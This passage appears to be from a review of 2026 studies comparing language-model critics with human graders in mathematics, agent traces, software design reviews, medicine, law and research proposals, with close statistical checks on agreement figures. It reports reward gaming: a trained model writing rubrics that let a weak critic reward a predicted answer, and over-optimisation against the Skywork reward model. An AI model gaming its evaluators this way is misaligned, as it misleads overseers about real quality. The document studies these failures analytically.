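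*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a fuller paper on the method, compares critics of five sizes. The second column shows the trained model's average over 12 benchmarks. The third shows how often each critic, using the trained rubrics, picked the better answer on the RewardBench 2 test.

| Critic size | Trained model | Critic picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9 | 22.1% |
| 1.7B | 69.3 | 46.0% |
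| 4B | 66.5 | 61.6% |
| 8B | 67.1 | 59.5% |
| 14B | 69.0 | 67.6% |

Here the 14B critic did slightly better than the 0.6B one, but there is no clear trend with size. The 0.6B critic's result differs by 2 points between the two papers, which use different rewards for the rubric writer, so gaps of this size are weak evidence for any ranking. More surprisingly, a critic three times as accurate on the test didn't train a clearly better model.

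The explanation lies in how the method divides the work:

1. Qwen3-8B writes a rubric for a question, and separately writes several answers.
2. The small critic, which never changes, scores the answers against the rubric. These scores train Qwen3-8B to write better answers.
3. Qwen3-8B also learns to write rubrics that help the critic separate better answers from worse ones. Many of these pairs match a recent answer with one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the recent one is better.

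Over time, the share of rubric criteria that gave a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics problem, 80% of the marks depended on a single criterion, that the solution should reach "the correct maximum area of 144". A small critic can't work out the area reliably, but it can check whether 144 appears. The rubric made up for the critic's weakness at solving problems, much as human reference answers did for Qwen 2.5 7B on finance questions.

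Here, however, nobody checks the references. If Qwen3-8B predicts the wrong answer, the critic will reward solutions that give that answer. Li and colleagues describe the change as a shift from verifying proofs to checking answers.

The rubrics' effect on accuracy also varied by critic. Compared with rubrics from the untrained model, they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a critic on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4%. OLMo-3-7B's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 43.9%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 30.1% to 28.7%.

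Training with a critic that had a high test score didn't necessarily produce a good model either. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that outputs one number per answer, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but the model trained on its scores averaged 59.7, the lowest in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well without being better.

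That failure hardly affected the mathematics scores. Every method in the main comparison, including the one that used Skywork's scores, scored between 94% and 96% on GSM8K and between 92% and 95% on MATH. The averages differed mainly because of other tasks, such as a programming test on which scores ranged from 47.9% to 86.2%. The comparison also omits Qwen3-8B's results before this training, so it doesn't show how much training with any of the critics improved the model.

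## Critics compared with people outside mathematics

Two graders who disagree about a mathematical step can usually settle it by working through the step. Outside mathematics that is often impossible, because a step may be a web search, a legal argument or a prediction about how an experiment will turn out. In several studies from 2026, critics and people judged the same material in such fields. Their agreement ranged from almost perfect to barely better than chance, and it depended more on what the critic was asked than on the field.

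### Steps taken by agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, with a total of 8,509 steps. Two trained annotators labelled each step as helpful, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is reasonable but makes no progress, such as following a valid link to a page that no longer loads. Later steps that depend on an error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it.

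The best of 20 critics, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning enabled, matched the human labels on 81.6% of the steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of the runs. Hard2Verify showed the same kind of gap between the two measures.

The published counts imply that about 63% of the steps are helpful, so a critic that called every step helpful would score about 63%, which is a baseline for the 81.6%. The table compares this baseline with some of the real critics on the four sources of tasks: questions that need several lookups (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), function calls (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-Bench).

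| Critic | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step helpful | 53% | 38% | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 72.3% | 70.9% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 35.8% | 65.0% | 57.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.3% | 36.6% | 64.6% | 56.9% | 54.4% |

Eight of the eleven open critics scored below 63% overall, and on BFCL only two of the 20 critics clearly beat a baseline that calls every step helpful. Scores were lower on GAIA than on HotpotQA, which Fan and colleagues attribute to harder tasks that hurt small critics most. Qwen3-4B fell by 23 points, but the baseline would have fallen by 15, because a far larger share of GAIA's steps are wrong. Much of a lenient critic's fall may therefore come from that larger share of wrong steps.

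The annotators agreed with each other on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.767), which seems to put them well ahead of the best critic, though they could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models while they worked. To test whether the suggestions had influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of the steps.

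Fan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the suggestions made the work easier without introducing much bias. However, the original labels came from a discussion between two people, and a third person would normally match their consensus at least as often as the two matched each other. The lower figure therefore suggests that the shared suggestions raised agreement somewhat. Gemini is close to human performance on single steps when measured against 84%. Its lead over the other critics can't be due to the suggestions, because those came from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

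There is no human figure to compare with the 65.8% for identifying the first error. The physics annotators named the same step less than half the time, so some of the answers in the remaining third may be defensible.

Neutral steps gave the critics the most trouble, and they often labelled them as helpful. Whether a search was useful may become clear only later, when the agent uses its results or ignores them. Part of the difficulty is also just learning where the annotators draw the line. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, its agreement with the human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. (Each task has five runs, so some of the 200 may share a task with the training data.)

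Step verdicts also helped somewhat in choosing among eight runs at the same GAIA task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the critic and reasoning switched on, picking the first run it judged successful gave a correct answer on 56.6% of tasks. Using its step verdicts to choose among the runs it judged successful raised this to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the difference four tasks.

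### Criteria that settle the hard part in advance

Critics come much closer to people when someone else has already decided what a good answer contains. In *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed 58 design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Experts had discussed each proposal in public before accepting a revised version. Three language models turned those discussions into 1,709 yes-or-no criteria, and researchers checked each criterion against the discussion and changed or removed 412.

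One proposal changed how Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of computers, allocates graphics processors. Suppose two jobs each need four processors and the cluster has only four. The proposed scheduler could give each job two and hold them there, so each job would wait for the other's processors. An agent has to find this flaw by thinking through the design, while the critic only has to decide whether the agent's review points it out.

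Two people checked 28 of the agents' reviews against the criteria, making 852 decisions each. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the decisions (kappa 0.75). Three critics, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave three verdicts each on the same decisions. A single critic verdict agreed with one person's decision 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74). The majority of the nine verdicts matched 95.8% of the 763 decisions on which both people agreed, so it disagreed with both people about 32 times.

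The same models were far worse at finding the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the study, scored 0.447 out of 1, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 0.14. Of the criteria, 35.6% were not met by any agent. All nine verdicts were the same in 86% of cases across the whole benchmark, so Gemini can't have judged very differently from the other two critics. A written criterion therefore seems to make up for most of a critic's weakness in solving, as reference answers did for small critics on finance questions.

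The kappa of 0.74 doesn't measure the harder task of deciding whether an objection is sound when the experts never raised it. An agent may well notice a real problem that the discussion missed, but Hamblin and colleagues neither credit nor penalize the agent for such objections, since they have no reliable way to grade them.

In a medical study, *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a critic similar help with single steps. The critic, GPT-5-mini, judged how a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoned about radiology and pathology images. GPT-5-mini received the right answer and a reference explanation, and accepted any step that fitted the explanation or helped to reach the answer. A medical student applied the same rules to 355 steps from 100 answers.

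| What the critic judged | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the step fit the reference explanation? | 355 | 85.2% | 0.714 |
| Does the step help to reach the answer? | 355 | 82.9% | 0.668 |
| Is the step valid (either of the above)? | 355 | 84.8% | 0.709 |
| Is the final answer right? | 600 | 86.4% | 0.713 |

When given references, the critic agreed with the student about as well on steps as on final answers. In most of the mathematical studies, where critics had no reference, steps were much harder to judge than final answers. The medical study's rules also make steps easier to judge, because a step can pass by naming the right answer, whether or not the reasoning around it is medically sound.

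The kappa of 0.709 is also slightly too high to be correct, because two sets of yes-or-no labels that agree 84.8% of the time can't have a kappa above about 0.70. This discrepancy is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.07 either way. The larger problem is that only one student judged the steps, so nobody knows how often two medically trained people would have agreed on them.

### Legal steps that are almost never missing

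Even when raw agreement is very high, we may learn little from it about the graders. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases before the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court asks in turn whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students read 60 of the model's assessments and marked whether each of these four steps was present, producing 720 labels for 240 steps.

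The students agreed with each other 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because they labeled almost no steps "missing". The published figures imply that only about 13 of the 720 labels were "missing", and that they fell on 11 different steps. No step received that label from all three students.

Now suppose the students had scattered those 13 labels at random. The share of "missing" labels is q = 13/720 ≈ 0.018, and three students fail to agree on a step with probability 3q(1 − q), so

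expected number of disputed steps = 240 × 3 × 0.018 × 0.982 ≈ 12.8.

They actually disputed 11. Kappa can also be written as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

kappa = 1 − 11/12.8 ≈ 0.14.

When one student called a step missing, each of the others agreed only about 15% of the time. That is well above the usual rate of 1.8%, but the 15% figure is based on just two steps that two students both marked.

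Raina and colleagues describe the low kappa as a known artefact of lopsided labels and regard the agreement as strong. They are right that the students' assessments agree, since the students clearly think GPT-5.4 almost always covers the four steps. But the figures don't show that the students could recognise a missing step, because three people who ticked "present" every time without reading would have agreed 100% of the time.

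The kappa of 0.14 isn't evidence that the students were careless, either. It depends on 13 labels, and if GPT-5.4 never really left out a step, those labels are slips or borderline cases, which we shouldn't expect to match. The sample has too few missing steps to test the graders. Deleting a step from some of the assessments would have fixed that.

The same problem affects the critics' results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the students on 96% to 98% of the steps. A critic that always answered "present" would have matched most of the students on about 238 of the 240 steps, or 99%.

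The students also rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each step covered the court's own reasoning. The three critics' ratings agreed with one another much more than the students' ratings did (0.41 against 0.09, on a measure that corrects for chance). Each critic's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the critics consistently follow a pattern of their own and cannot replace people.

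That may be true, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish it. If two students' ratings correlate at about 0.09, the reliability of an average over three of them is

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23.

Even a critic with perfect judgment would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. Compared with this rough limit, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks much less like a failure. Averaged over all the cases, the critics and the students also ranked the three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study therefore gives more support for using critics to compare prompts than to rate a single argument.

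### Choosing between research proposals

Critics compare least favourably with people on research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

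The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The best of 19 critics, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues used 85 of the pairs to estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The test is even more selective, using only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. On ordinary pairs, a critic that matched people 60% of the time would therefore not obviously be worse than another person.

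The sample is also small. For a critic that guesses, the standard error on 92 pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

so guessing produces anything from about 40% to 60% in 95 tests out of 100. Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. Moreover, it is the best of 19, and if 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, at least one of them would get 55 or more of the 92 right about half the time. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, at 17 points with a margin of about 13. Both margins should really be wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

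Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58% with the same change in setting. No other model improved in both formats. But all these runs use the same 92 pairs, which may have happened to suit Fable 5.

The other 18 critics all scored within two standard errors of chance. The lowest scored about 41%, but that doesn't necessarily mean it systematically prefers the worse proposal. If all 19 critics had chosen at random, at least one would probably have scored that low.

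Each proposal answered a question about AI safety. Some of the critics' errors came from focusing on how well it did so, although the instructions told both researchers and critics not to. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the critics' justifications depended on how well the proposals answered it. Removing the question from the prompt improved the critics' scores on such pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved some critics' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

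Showing critics examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the justifications that models often used the examples to work out which techniques a given researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for judging the proposal.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody has run the proposed experiments. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to misreading, 23% to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading can correct a misreading, but only results can settle different expectations, and there may be no way to settle disagreements about what is valuable.

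A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. Under the published schedule, each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the critics had no web search. The test therefore compares quick judgments and doesn't show how well either side might do with more time.

### How much a small validation sample can show

Many papers use a critic to label their data and report a short comparison with people to show that it is reliable. Agreement is often highest on the easiest questions. For example, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied how models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each response by whether the solver had tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 responses, its labels had a kappa of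 0.94 with each of two people, who had a kappa of 0.96 with each other.

One of the problems asks for the number of licence plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. A solver multiplied out the possibilities anyway. The correct label for that response is "solved", because the prompt tells the critic to ignore whether the reasoning is right. The Llama model's kappa of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that it can describe what a solver did, but the task didn't test whether it can check the work. On Hard2Verify, where it had to judge whether each step was right, the same model caught 10% of the wrong steps.

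The two people also wrote the paper, and they labelled the responses using the critic's prompt. Rahman and colleagues and Xie and colleagues likewise checked their critics' verdicts themselves. Authors know what they meant by an ambiguous instruction, so they may agree with each other more than outsiders would. That probably matters little for a question as simple as this one, but it would matter more for deciding whether a proof's justification is sufficient.

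A hundred items leave room for a fair number of errors. A kappa of 0.94 on this sample corresponds to about three disagreements, and three in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 8.5%. Larger samples can also be smaller than they look, because items from the same response tend to be alike. If each response supplies m items whose errors correlate at ρ, then

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

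The 852 decisions in *SLR-Eval* come from only 28 reviews, or about 30 per review, while the 355 medical steps come from 100 answers, or between three and four per answer. If decisions within a review, and steps within an answer, have a modest correlation of 0.05, the 852 decisions are as informative as about 345 independent ones, and the 355 steps as about 315. The two samples would then be almost equally informative, although *SLR-Eval* has more than twice as many items.

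The number of flawed items in the sample matters most, because only those items count toward the detection rate. Measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 flawed items. If one step in ten is wrong, people have to label about 960 steps to find that many. The medical sample has plenty of invalid steps, but the legal sample has almost no missing steps.

Even a good sample of answers represents only the solver that produced them. Jung and colleagues validated GPT-5-mini on an untrained model's answers, then used its step verdicts to train several solvers. The agreement found in that validation may not hold for the trained solvers' answers, so they also had two other critics judge those answers. The table shows the share of answers in which the first invalid step came early.

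| Critic | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (used in training) | 58.6% | 13.4% | 45.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 16.7% | 38.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 19.4% | 32.9 points |

The improvement was large under all three critics, so most of it doesn't depend on how GPT-5-mini in particular judges. But it was largest under GPT-5-mini, which had supplied the rewards, and more than a quarter smaller under GPT-5.4.
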